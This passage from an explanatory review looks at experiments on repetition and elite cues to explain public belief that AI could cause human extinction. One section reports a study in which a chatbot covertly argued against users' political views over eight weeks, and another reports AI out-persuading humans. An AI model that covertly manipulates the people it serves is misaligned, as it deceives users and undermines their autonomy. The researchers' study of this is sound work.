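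Studies that follow one warning through time avoid much of this difficulty. The climate researchers compared quarters in which Americans worried more with quarters in which they worried less, so they did not have to decide whether the warning had succeeded. But speeches, headlines and recessions came in the same quarters, which makes their effects hard to separate.

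## Experiments on repetition, 1977 to 2026

Laboratory experiments can test repetition by itself, without a news event, a new argument or a famous speaker. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, first reported the repetition effect. They gave people 60 statements about politics, sports, the arts and other fields, and asked them how sure they were that each was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were correct. One of the false statements, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies".

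Participants rated the truth of statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and others in only one. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same. If participants had become more trusting with practice, both sets of ratings would have risen.

Most later experiments use a shorter version, which Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, describe. Participants first read or hear a set of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. After a delay they judge the truth of a longer list, about half of it old and half new. Researchers usually swap the sets between participants, so that each statement is old for some people and new for others, and differences between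 the statements cancel out. The effect size is then

$$d = \frac{\bar{T}_{\text{old}} - \bar{T}_{\text{new}}}{s}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average truth rating and $s$ the spread of the answers.

### Why familiar statements seem true

Processing fluency, or how easily people take in a statement, is still the most common explanation. People may learn to rely on it as a sign of truth because true statements tend to be easier to take in. Experiments without repetition support this explanation. Hassan and Barber (2021) recount in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* that people rate statements as truer if the typeface is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that the effect can reverse when participants learn to associate ease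 with falsehood.

The referential theory explains the effect through memory instead. Someone who reads that the zipper was invented in Norway forms a link between zippers and Norway. At the second reading the link already exists, so the statement seems more coherent and therefore truer. The two theories are compatible, since linked ideas are also easier to process, but they make different predictions about a new statement that shares most of its words with an old one but means something different. If only ease of processing mattered, the shared words should make the new statement seem truer. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports that people rated a statement as less true after seeing one with similar wording and an incompatible meaning. This favours the referential theory. It also suggests that people who have often heard that AI will end poverty might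 find it slightly harder to believe that AI will end humanity.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that believing repeated statements is rational when sources are mostly credible but sometimes make errors. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a source gets a yes-or-no matter right 80% of the time, and each of its errors is an independent slip. A listener who starts at 50% should be 80% sure after hearing the claim once. After hearing it twice, the listener should be surer still:

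$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 94\%$$

A third report would raise this to about 98%. The gains shrink from 30 points to 14 and then to 4, so diminishing returns alone do not show faulty reasoning. But the calculation assumes that each report is independent. Laboratory participants see the same sentence again, which gives them no new evidence, yet they believe it more. They may be applying a habit that works well enough in other settings.

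### How large the effect is

In 2010 Alice Dechêne and three colleagues combined 51 studies and found an effect size of about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition. Henderson and colleagues later questioned these figures. Twenty-three of the studies had not reported the spread of their answers, so Dechêne's team estimated it from the others. The team also published no formal test of whether journals preferred positive results. Henderson's catalogue of the research gave reason to suspect that they did, since 96% of the studies in it reported a statistically significant effect.

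Ye and colleagues had far more material: 182 studies with 31,184 participants, which yielded 366 effect sizes. They found that less precise studies, which are mostly the small ones, tended to report larger effects. This would happen if researchers left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. To correct for it, they fitted an equation of this form:

$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 SE_i^2 + e_i$$

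Here $g_i$ is an effect size ($g$ is $d$ with a small adjustment for sample size), $SE_i$ is its standard error, and $e_i$ is the remainder. The intercept $\beta_0$ estimates the effect in a study so large that its standard error is zero. It was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Ye's team also had to fill in many missing values, including 136 standard deviations. When they substituted the most extreme plausible values, the average effect was between 0.35 and 0.44.

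The variances Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effect varies between experimental conditions with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a fifth of them are zero or negative.

| Condition | Effect size (g) | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
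| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| People judged the truth of the statements at first | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| A cue indicated that the statement was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 33 |
| A cue indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Truth test more than a week later | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |
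| Separate groups saw repeated and new statements | 0.17 | −0.28 to 0.61 | 5 |

The repetition effect depends most on what people do when they first see a statement. Those who have to judge immediately whether it is true hardly show the effect later, perhaps because they draw on what they know instead of on how easy the statement is to process. Ye and colleagues report that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. A headline about human extinction probably prompts more readers to ask "is that true?" than a fact about zippers does, so the repetition effect may be weaker for AI warnings than for trivia. Readers who scroll past the headline without thinking about it would get less protection.

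Cues that a statement is false can reverse the effect, so that people rate repeated statements as less true than new ones. Telling people afterwards that a statement was wrong had the largest effect (−1.12), and marking its source as unreliable also had a large one (−0.73), but simple labels such as "disputed" made no reliable difference. Each of these figures rests on 5 to 16 estimates. Hassan and Barber cite an experiment in which repetition increased belief even though participants knew the source was unreliable. One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that a source's reputation affects belief only if people still remember the source when they judge the statement.

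### Claims that people have reason to doubt

Few people have strong feelings about zippers, so judging how repetition might affect belief in a claim as startling as human extinction requires experiments with statements that participants had some reason to reject.

Psychologists long assumed that repetition could not override knowledge. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, recount how Lisa Fazio and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2015 by repeating statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". The Pacific is larger, as most people know, yet repetition still made the statements seem truer. Fazio's team compared two models of what happens in such cases. In the knowledge-first model, a person who knows the answer uses it, and ease matters only to those who don't. In the fluency-first model, people rely on ease when they feel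 it and consult their knowledge only otherwise. Let $k$ be the chance of knowing the answer, $f$ the chance of relying on ease, and $q$ the chance that somebody with nothing else to go on guesses "true". The probability of accepting a false statement is then

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-k)\,[f + (1-f)\,q]$$

$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = f + (1-f)(1-k)\,q$$

If 80% of people know the answer, guesses split evenly, and repetition raises $f$ from 0.1 to 0.2, acceptance rises from 11% to 12% in the knowledge-first model and from 19% to 28% in the fluency-first model. The fluency-first model fitted the data. The choice between the models matters less for AI extinction, because nobody can look up the answer, and in both models repetition can raise acceptance when people don't know the answer.

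In 2018 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues repeated absurd statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square" and found no effect on belief. In 2019 Fazio and colleagues suggested that repetition increases belief in every statement by the same amount, but changes a true-or-false answer only when someone is already close to the line between the two. Lacassagne and colleagues therefore used a finer scale, from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true), and showed 232 Americans eight highly implausible statements five times each, including "Elephants run faster than cheetahs". Repetition raised the average rating slightly, from −43.6 for new statements to −41.2 for repeated ones, but participants still thought the statements were false. About 53% of participants rated the repeated statements higher, 28% rated them lower, and the rest rated both the same.

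If Fazio is right, repeating the AI warning should increase belief most among people who find it conceivable and very little among those who find it ridiculous. The American polls of 2023 suggest that both groups are large.

News headlines are closer to the way people meet such claims. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports two experiments in which participants who first rated how interesting some headlines were later judged them more accurate than new ones, while those who first rated how truthful they were did not. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* describes a study in which one group saw false headlines about COVID-19 vaccines once and another saw them several times. Several exposures raised the average accuracy rating of anti-vaccine headlines from 2.18 to 2.56 (d = 0.33), but the rise for pro-vaccine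 headlines was too small to distinguish from chance. People's intention to get vaccinated did not change in either case. A claim can evidently become more believable without affecting what people plan to do, which may help explain why so many voters who think AI could end humanity give the issue low priority.

Repetition can also increase belief in claims that contradict people's convictions. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 47 and 110 Americans who accepted climate science (*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, 2024). Participants saw each claim for eight seconds, spent 15 minutes on other tasks, and then rated the truth of repeated and new claims from 1 to 6.

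| Average rating by people who accept climate science | New claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical claims, first experiment | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Sceptical claims, second experiment | 3.18 | 3.78 |
| Claims in line with climate science, first experiment | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| Claims in line with climate science, second experiment | 3.70 | 4.56 |

In the second experiment, a single earlier showing raised the average rating of sceptical claims from just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5 to just above it. Even the 36 participants whom a standard questionnaire classed as "Alarmed" about the climate rated sceptical claims higher if they had seen them before (3.50 against 2.97). The effect also held for claims that participants identified as sceptical, so it was not simply due to participants misunderstanding the claims.

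The statements probably threatened these people's views less than the word "sceptical" implies. Half of those in the first experiment were true, and a true detail that climate sceptics like to mention is far easier to accept than the statement that global warming is a hoax. Jiang and colleagues also excluded nearly half the responses to the first experiment, mostly from people who had looked up answers or failed a check for bots, and they had too few climate sceptics to test the reverse case. Still, the result is relevant to both sides of the argument over AI, because people who dismiss the danger may find it a little more credible each time they hear a warning, and people who fear it may find reassurance more credible in the same way.

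### The second encounter adds most

Most experiments repeat a statement once or twice, but someone who follows the news may have heard the claim that AI could cause human extinction dozens of times. Hassan and Barber tested more repetitions. Participants spent about an hour rating how interesting they found trivia statements, some of which appeared many times. A week later, they rated the truth of old and new statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

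| Times shown a week earlier | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

One earlier showing, which made the truth test the second encounter, raised the average by 0.51 points in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. That is about half of everything that 9 or 27 showings achieved. Beyond nine showings, Hassan and Barber found no statistically significant gain. They concluded that belief follows a logarithmic curve,

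$$T(n) = a + b\,\ln(n+1)$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier showings. On such a curve belief never stops rising, but each further gain of the same size requires twice as many encounters.

The real curve may be flatter still. According to the equation, going from 9 showings to 27 should add about one and a half times as much as the first showing did. In the second experiment it added 0.09 points, against 0.62 for the first showing. Hassan and Barber showed only that a logarithmic curve fit better than a straight line, and their samples were too small to settle its exact shape. All the showings also took place in a single sitting. Hassan and Barber expect repetitions to have more effect when they are further apart, as warnings in the news usually are.

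Repetition can also work against a speaker. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback, who put the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" one, three, five or seven times into a newspaper interview supposedly given by the founder of a microcredit system. Repetition made the sentence more believable by making it familiar, but it also led readers to notice the attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which made the sentence less believable. Campaigners and company founders who warn about AI are in a similar position, whereas most experiments use trivia with no visible author trying to persuade anyone. Repetition has a comparable limit in advertising, where one meta-analysis found that attitudes to an advertisement improved for up to about ten exposures and then worsened.

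### One speaker or many

Hassan and Barber varied how often people met a statement but left open whether the number of different speakers matters. It should matter little on the fluency account, because repetition makes a sentence easier to process whoever says it, but a great deal on the rational account if the speakers reached their views independently. In the calculation above, the second report raised the listener's confidence from 80% to 94% only because it was independent of the first. A careful reader should count one scientist's warning repeated in a hundred newspapers as one opinion. A hundred scientists who had each studied the question would be much stronger evidence, but few readers can tell which of the two they are seeing.

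*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* provides indirect evidence. Participants gave higher truth ratings to statements from experts or reliable news sources than to those from laypeople or dubious ones. Earlier exposure raised the ratings whatever the source. Credibility and familiarity can therefore both contribute to belief, so a warning from a new, trusted speaker could still sway people who would no longer be swayed by further repetition. A poll taken after the warning could not separate the speaker's effect from that of repetition.

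Rewording seems to matter little. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between statements repeated word for word (0.36) and those repeated only in substance (0.63, from 16 estimates). News reports that phrase the AI claim differently should therefore still count as repetition.

### From standard deviations to percentages

Polls report percentages, so an effect size needs converting before anyone can compare the two. Suppose that opinions form a bell curve and that people agree with a claim when their opinion lies above some threshold. If 40% agree, the threshold is about 0.25 standard deviations above the average. Moving everyone's opinion up by 0.2 standard deviations puts about 48% of people above the threshold, and moving it by 0.5 puts about 60% there. In general,

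$$p_1 = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0) + d\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the share agreeing beforehand, $p_1$ the share agreeing afterwards, and $\Phi$ the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

| Share agreeing beforehand | After a shift of 0.2 | After a shift of 0.37 | After a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 9% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 22% | 28% | 34% | 39% |
| 40% | 48% | 55% | 60% |

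The starting values in the 9% and 22% rows are Rethink Priorities' American results for extinction within 10 and within 50 years. The same shift adds 15 points to a starting value of 40% but 3 points to one of 2%, which is why the effect is so hard to detect for absurd statements, as Fazio suggested.

These percentages are better treated as an upper bound on what repetition alone could do to public opinion. In nearly all the experiments, the same person rates old and new statements side by side, which makes the familiar ones stand out. Hassan and Barber deliberately mixed the two because the contrast makes the effect easier to observe. A poll compares a whole population before and after a period of publicity, and respondents don't see a matching set of unfamiliar claims about AI. Only five of the 366 estimates in the 2026 meta-analysis came from comparing separate groups of people, and their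 average of 0.17 is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Averaging also makes the effect size larger. Researchers usually average each participant's ratings over several statements, and these averages vary less from person to person than answers to a single question do, so the same change in ratings is divided by a smaller spread. If answers to a single poll question varied twice as much as the averages, a laboratory effect of 0.4 would become 0.2.

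The delays are also short, with about three-quarters of the estimates coming from tests on the same day as the first exposure, often within minutes. The average after more than a week was 0.25, although Ye and colleagues could not show that delay itself made a reliable difference. Most trivia statements are new to the participants, whereas many people had met the idea of killer machines in films before any scientist warned them about it, so they may already have had the encounter that adds the most to belief.

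### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Experiments in which people receive a message over weeks of ordinary life are much rarer. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and each person in one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

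Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. (The bell-curve formula would allow about 14 points at most for a shift of 0.36, so it is only a rough guide to how people answer a yes-or-no question.)

The covert chatbot offered arguments instead of repeating one sentence, so this was not a direct test of the repetition effect. It also offered them only when the subject came up, so people who rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot would have seen few of them. But most people also come across warnings about AI only occasionally, while doing something else. For that kind of exposure, 1 point is probably a more realistic guide than the 15 or 20 points that the laboratory figures suggest.

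The effect of open persuasion may not last either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that opinion had moved by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with an AI system, but that only 1.9 points remained when the researchers recontacted the same people in September 2026. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the 21 points faded at the same rate as the AI system's effect, about 3 would be left.

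If repetition is the main reason people come to believe in AI extinction risk, these experiments suggest that polls should show belief rising when the claim first reaches a large audience and then changing very little, however many more warnings follow. The rise should be greatest among people who had not met the idea before and did not find it absurd. American polls may have missed part of this rise, because YouGov first asked its concern question in April 2023, after the open letter had made headlines. A steady climb since then would point to another cause, such as more trusted speakers, better arguments or the progress of AI itself.

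## Experiments on elite cues, 1992 to 2026

If familiarity alone makes a claim believable, it should not matter who repeats it. Research on elite cues starts from the opposite assumption, and much of it builds on a model that the political scientist John Zaller published in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In this model, a message changes someone's view only if the person receives it (notices and understands it) and then accepts it:

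$$P(\text{change}) = P(\text{receive}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{receive})$$

*John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, sets out the assumptions behind the two terms. People who are more engaged with an issue receive more of the messages about it. People resist messages that conflict with their political leanings only if they know enough to notice the conflict. Someone who doesn't know that a proposal comes from the opposing party cannot reject it for that reason. Paying attention to politics therefore makes people more likely to receive an opponent's message and less likely to accept it.

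The model also describes how people answer polls. In the version taught on MIT OpenCourseWare, they average whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. A warning in the morning's news can therefore raise the concern a poll records that evening, even if it has little lasting effect.

### When leaders agree and when they split

Suppose that a warning about AI reaches 20% of people who pay little attention to politics, 50% of those who pay some, and 90% of those who follow it closely. If the leaders of both parties endorse the warning, nobody has a partisan reason to reject it, so assume that 80% of the people it reaches accept it. The warning then persuades 16% of the inattentive, 40% of the middle group and 72% of the attentive in each party.

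Now suppose that one party's leaders issue the warning and the other party's leaders deny it. People accept their own leaders' message as before, but the more attentive they are, the more often they reject the other side's. For supporters of the party that issues the warning, the numbers might look like this:

| | Little attention | Some attention | Close attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving each message | 20% | 50% | 90% |
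| Chance of accepting their own leaders' warning | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Persuaded by the warning | 16% | 40% | 72% |
| Chance of accepting the other party's denial | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Persuaded by the denial | 14% | 20% | 9% |
| Balance in favour of the warning | +2 | +20 | +63 |

For supporters of the other party, the signs in the last row are reversed. The balance does not predict a poll result, because many people already hold the view their leaders recommend. When elites split, the views of attentive partisans diverge, while those of inattentive partisans hardly change. The denial most persuades people with a middling level of attention, because the least attentive miss it and the most attentive reject it.

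Both patterns occur outside the model. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* describes Canada early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the federal parties agreed that the threat was serious and the public did not divide along party lines. American leaders have often disagreed about science. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* reports that in such cases Republicans and Democrats with college degrees tend to differ more than those with less education. This is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the disagreement.

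In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) found the same pattern in a 2008 survey of registered voters. On taxes, the Iraq war, global warming and several other issues, the gap between the parties was widest among the people who knew most about politics. In the best-informed quarter, 63% of those who wanted to withdraw from Iraq favoured government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. The parties had bundled these positions together, though no obvious logic connects them. Zaller acknowledged that a survey taken at one moment cannot rule out that informed people reached these positions by reasoning from their own values.

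He still defended the core of the model but thought he had claimed too much for it. Politicians often guess what voters want and say that, so a cue may reflect public opinion as well as shape it. His book had also imagined a country where experts work out the best policy and politicians pass it on to the public. By 2012 he thought interest groups, activists and political intellectuals were more likely to start the process. If so, a scientific warning would depend on an organised group taking it up. He also took seriously political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Elite cues could therefore make people more concerned about extinction without making the issue a higher priority for them.

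### Party loyalty against the content of a proposal

*Party Over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, reports the best-known experiment on party cues. Cohen gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, all with strong views on welfare, an invented newspaper report about a welfare proposal. Depending on the version each student read, a family with one child would receive either almost $800 a month plus food stamps, housing aid and college tuition, or $250 a month and few other benefits. The report also described the plan as backed either by 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse.

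After excluding seven students' answers, Cohen found that party endorsement had a very large effect. On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when told that Democrats backed it and 3.15 when told that Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when told that Republicans backed it and 2.69 when told that Democrats did. When they knew the parties' positions, liberals did not prefer the generous plan and conservatives did not prefer the harsh one. The students denied that the parties' positions had influenced them. They rated the influence of the proposal's details on their opinion at 5.71 out of 7, and that of the views of typical Democrats or Republicans at 3.25. Polls that ask people why they fear AI may therefore not detect the effect of elite cues.

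Cohen also found, without having predicted it, that each party was more persuasive when it took an unexpected position. With Republican backing, the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. With Democratic backing, the harsh plan averaged 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, though this smaller difference could more easily be due to chance. One of his explanations was that people trust speakers who argue against their apparent interests. Company founders who call their own product dangerous might gain trust in this way, unless listeners suspect that the warning is advertising.

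The students were unusually committed partisans, and real parties are seldom so united. The report also quoted politicians from both sides, so readers saw some rhetoric along with the endorsement. In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock published two experiments with more encouraging results. His participants read about a proposal to expand or cut health care for poor people, and he varied both its content and the party that supported it. When participants had information about the content, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the party cue did. Cohen had also described his welfare plans in detail, so access to facts cannot fully explain the difference, but his choice of committed partisans may explain part of it.

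Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, used two large experiments to test whether facts or careful thinking reduce the influence of party cues. Information about the policy did, but effortful thinking by itself did not. Thinking harder may help little when someone knows only the party's position, and most people know little about how an AI system might escape human control.

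The effect of facts also depends on how far apart the parties appear to be. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) ran two survey experiments, on oil drilling and immigration. They varied the strength of the arguments for and against a proposal, the party endorsements, and whether participants learned that the parties were close or far apart. When the parties seemed close, people tended to follow the stronger argument. When the parties seemed far apart, people followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in these opinions.

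### When an expert's endorsement is enough

Guisinger and Saunders, in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017), compared experts and party figures directly on nine foreign policy issues. About 2,000 Americans answered their questions as part of a large national survey in 2012. On each issue, a control group read a short description. Three other groups also read a view that many experts held, worded identically but attributed to experts of no stated party, Democratic experts or Republican experts. The table shows how the share agreeing with the experts changed on four of the issues, in percentage points.

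| Position and respondents | Agreed without a cue | Experts of no stated party | Own party's experts | Other party's experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation over China's currency: Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| No retaliation over China's currency: Republicans | 8% | +16 | +20 | +18 |
| Greater use of World Trade Organization disputes: Democrats | 19% | +16 | +20 | +4 |
| Greater use of World Trade Organization disputes: Republicans | 13% | +23 | +34 | +23 |
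| Moving naval forces towards China: Democrats | 38% | +7 | +9 | −1 |
| Moving naval forces towards China: Republicans | 56% | +9 | +5 | −6 |
| Cap and trade for greenhouse gases: Democrats | 58% | +1 | 0 | −11 |
| Cap and trade for greenhouse gases: Republicans | 18% | 0 | +11 | 0 |

Changes of six points or fewer in the table could easily be due to chance. The larger ones fit Guisinger and Saunders's explanation that a cue's effect depends on prior opinion. On China's currency and trade disputes, few people in either party agreed with the experts and the parties hardly differed, so an expert with no party label could move both sides about as much as a party figure could. On cap and trade (a system of tradable emission permits), the parties were already 40 points apart and neutral experts made no difference. Republican experts raised support among Republicans and lowered it by the same amount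 among Democrats, most of whom had favoured the policy. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock 2025) describes a similar pattern in other experiments, where a party's endorsement increased support among its followers and reduced it among its opponents.

The trade question is the closest parallel to AI extinction, because 74% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans in the control group said they did not know, and this lack of an opinion made people easy to sway. But the results for Syria are a reason for caution. Few people in either party supported military intervention there, and the parties differed little, yet cues had small effects in 2012 and almost none when the researchers repeated the question during the chemical weapons crisis of 2013. The researchers suggested that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left people with firm views. Daily experience with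 chatbots might likewise give people firm views on AI, in either direction.

The experiment's control group read neither the expert view nor the reasons given for it, so the 23-point rise combines the effects of an argument and a respected source. Only the differences between sources isolate the effect of a name, and on China's currency a party's name added very little.

### How much survives outside the laboratory

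Survey experiments present one clear cue to people who have agreed to read it, which in Zaller's model raises the chance of reception to nearly 100%. If a warning moves readers by 10 points but reaches 30% of the public, it moves the national figure by about 3 points. Near-certain reception also helps explain a result by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019). They told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal position and others that he supported a conservative one, and many Republicans followed him in either direction. Those who knew little about politics followed him most readily, although in ordinary life they would have been the least likely to hear his position.

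Experiments can also underestimate the effect of elite cues. On a prominent issue, members of the control group may already know where their party stands, so the experiment measures only what a reminder adds. An experiment in 2026 could find no effect because the same cue had already changed participants' beliefs two years earlier.

In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) sampled 70 real news articles about political proposals and prepared two versions of each, one with the party cues and one without. An earlier outline of the project, *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?*, describes taking articles from the Associated Press and masking the parties' positions. In the finished study, 12,177 Americans from representative samples read the articles, and the cues had "mostly modest effects" on their opinions. Real articles contain more information about the policy than most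 experimental texts, and their cues are often ambiguous because a reporter may quote supporters and critics from the same party.

Some real events have had larger effects. Bisgaard and Slothuus (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, used five rounds of interviews with the same Danes around two sudden reversals of welfare policy. Voters' opinions changed immediately and substantially, sometimes against their previous views. *Do voters follow?*, however, reports modest effects of party cues in Norway, where researchers interviewed the same people in four rounds, before, during and after a 2014 proposal to ban street begging. When one party changed its position, its voters did not automatically follow. Norwegians may have felt able to judge begging for themselves.

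A personal stake also limits a cue's effect. *Party over pocketbook* studied Danish public employees whose party had taken a position against their interests. The party's position moved its supporters at least as much as party cues had in earlier studies, but it only moderated the most extreme demands and did not lead employees to act against their interests. Extinction would affect everyone, but few people notice their stake in it from month to month as they do their pay.

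These mixed results partly reflect the choice of issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, combined existing data with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that cue effects vary between issues by one-third to two-thirds as much as they vary across published studies. An average from experiments on welfare or trade is therefore a poor guide to cue effects on AI. It is also uncertain how long even initially large effects last. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* notes that earlier research had left unclear whether cue effects outlast the survey.

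An argument can still persuade people when their party's leader opposes it. In 2023 Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand published an experiment in which 4,531 Americans saw arguments on 24 policy issues, with or without being told that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument was about as persuasive with the opposing cue as without it. Participants seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of information and add them up. Druckman and his colleagues had found that polarization weakens the effect of arguments, so the evidence conflicts on whether a president's denial would make voters less receptive to scientists or would pull them the other way without reducing the scientists' influence.

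### Messages that experts agree

Another kind of elite cue is a statement of how many experts share a view. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, in which this message raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate strengthens their belief that climate change is real and caused by humans, and makes them more worried. Belief and worry then increase support for public action.

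Telling people that scientists agree changes their perception of that agreement more than it changes their own beliefs. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments on contested scientific subjects and found an effect size of 0.55 on perceived agreement among scientists and 0.12 on belief in the facts themselves. In 2024, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues tested a message about scientific agreement on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries. It corrected underestimates of the agreement with an effect size of 0.47, but its effects on climate beliefs were between 0.06 and 0.10, and its effect on worry was about 0.05. It did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis had no further effect.

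Such a decline is what a chain of partial effects should produce. If a message raises perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, and each later step passes on only a part, the effect on policy support is the product of all three. With illustrative values of 0.2 and 0.3 for the later steps,

$$0.47 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.03$$

An experiment would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. If an ordinary study finds no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the chain is broken, but an effect that small would also have little practical use.

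Critics doubt that the later links are causal. Researchers randomly decide who sees the message but not whose perception changes, so they can show that the message changes perceived agreement but not that this change causes the later ones. People who trust scientists may both accept the 97% figure and become more worried, without the first change causing the second. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies risk perception, reanalysed the 2015 data and argued that people who saw the message did not change their climate beliefs or policy support reliably more than people who didn't see it. Van der Linden's team replied that the model predicts mainly indirect effects, and in 2019 reported the same chain in a study of more than 6,000 people. The replication makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't show that the later links are causal. The evidence for the first link is also open to question,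 because people who read "97%" and then estimate the share of scientists who agree may just be repeating the number.

Nobody can honestly send an equivalent message about AI extinction, because AI researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. A message could accurately say that many of them consider the risk serious, but this is a weaker cue than near-unanimity, and opponents could respond by citing eminent skeptics.

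### Facts are different from policies

Most of these experiments asked people whether they supported a policy, whereas the chance of extinction is a matter of fact. A loyal voter can adopt a party leader's policy without thinking the leader knows more about the world, because the leader is a natural authority on what the party wants. But a leader's factual claim is evidence only if the leader has some way of knowing whether it is true. Expertise should therefore affect beliefs about extinction risk more than it affects support for policies, and party loyalty should affect them less.

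Yet party cues do affect beliefs about facts. In his fourth study, Cohen found that a party's endorsement changed what people assumed about the policy and which moral values they connected with it. Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018), in *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*, examined perceptions of the economy with a panel study of a real change and a randomized experiment. In both, messages from party leaders substantially affected how much the parties' supporters differed in their views of economic conditions. People can check such messages against their own wages and shopping bills, but they have no comparable experience of extinction, so leaders may have even more influence over what their followers believe about it.

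Some of this influence is on the answers people give rather than on what they believe. In 2015 Bullock and three colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. Many respondents had evidently been answering to support their party. Researchers cannot use the same test on extinction risk because nobody knows the right answer, so a gap between the parties in how likely people say extinction is could also partly reflect party loyalty.

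A factual cue can also lower belief when the speaker means it as a warning. Suppose that a respected scientist puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and that listeners give this figure a weight of 40% and their own earlier estimate a weight of 60%:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.6\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4 \times 10\%$$

Someone who started at 1% moves up to 4.6%, but someone who started at 50% moves down to 34%. The same statement would raise the most common answer in Rethink Priorities' American survey (about 1%) and slightly lower the median (about 15%). A listener who lowers their estimate may still become more concerned, having learned that a scientist takes the danger seriously. A policy endorsement doesn't have this ambiguity, because it tells people which side to take.

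### What the experiments predict for AI

As long as the warnings come mainly from scientists and neither party opposes them, concern about extinction should rise among both Democrats and Republicans, and should rise most among people who follow the news. If repetition alone were driving concern, it would rise early and then level off. Polls would therefore favour the elite-cue explanation if concern rose again after a respected sceptic changed sides but did not rise after another speech by someone who had been warning for years.

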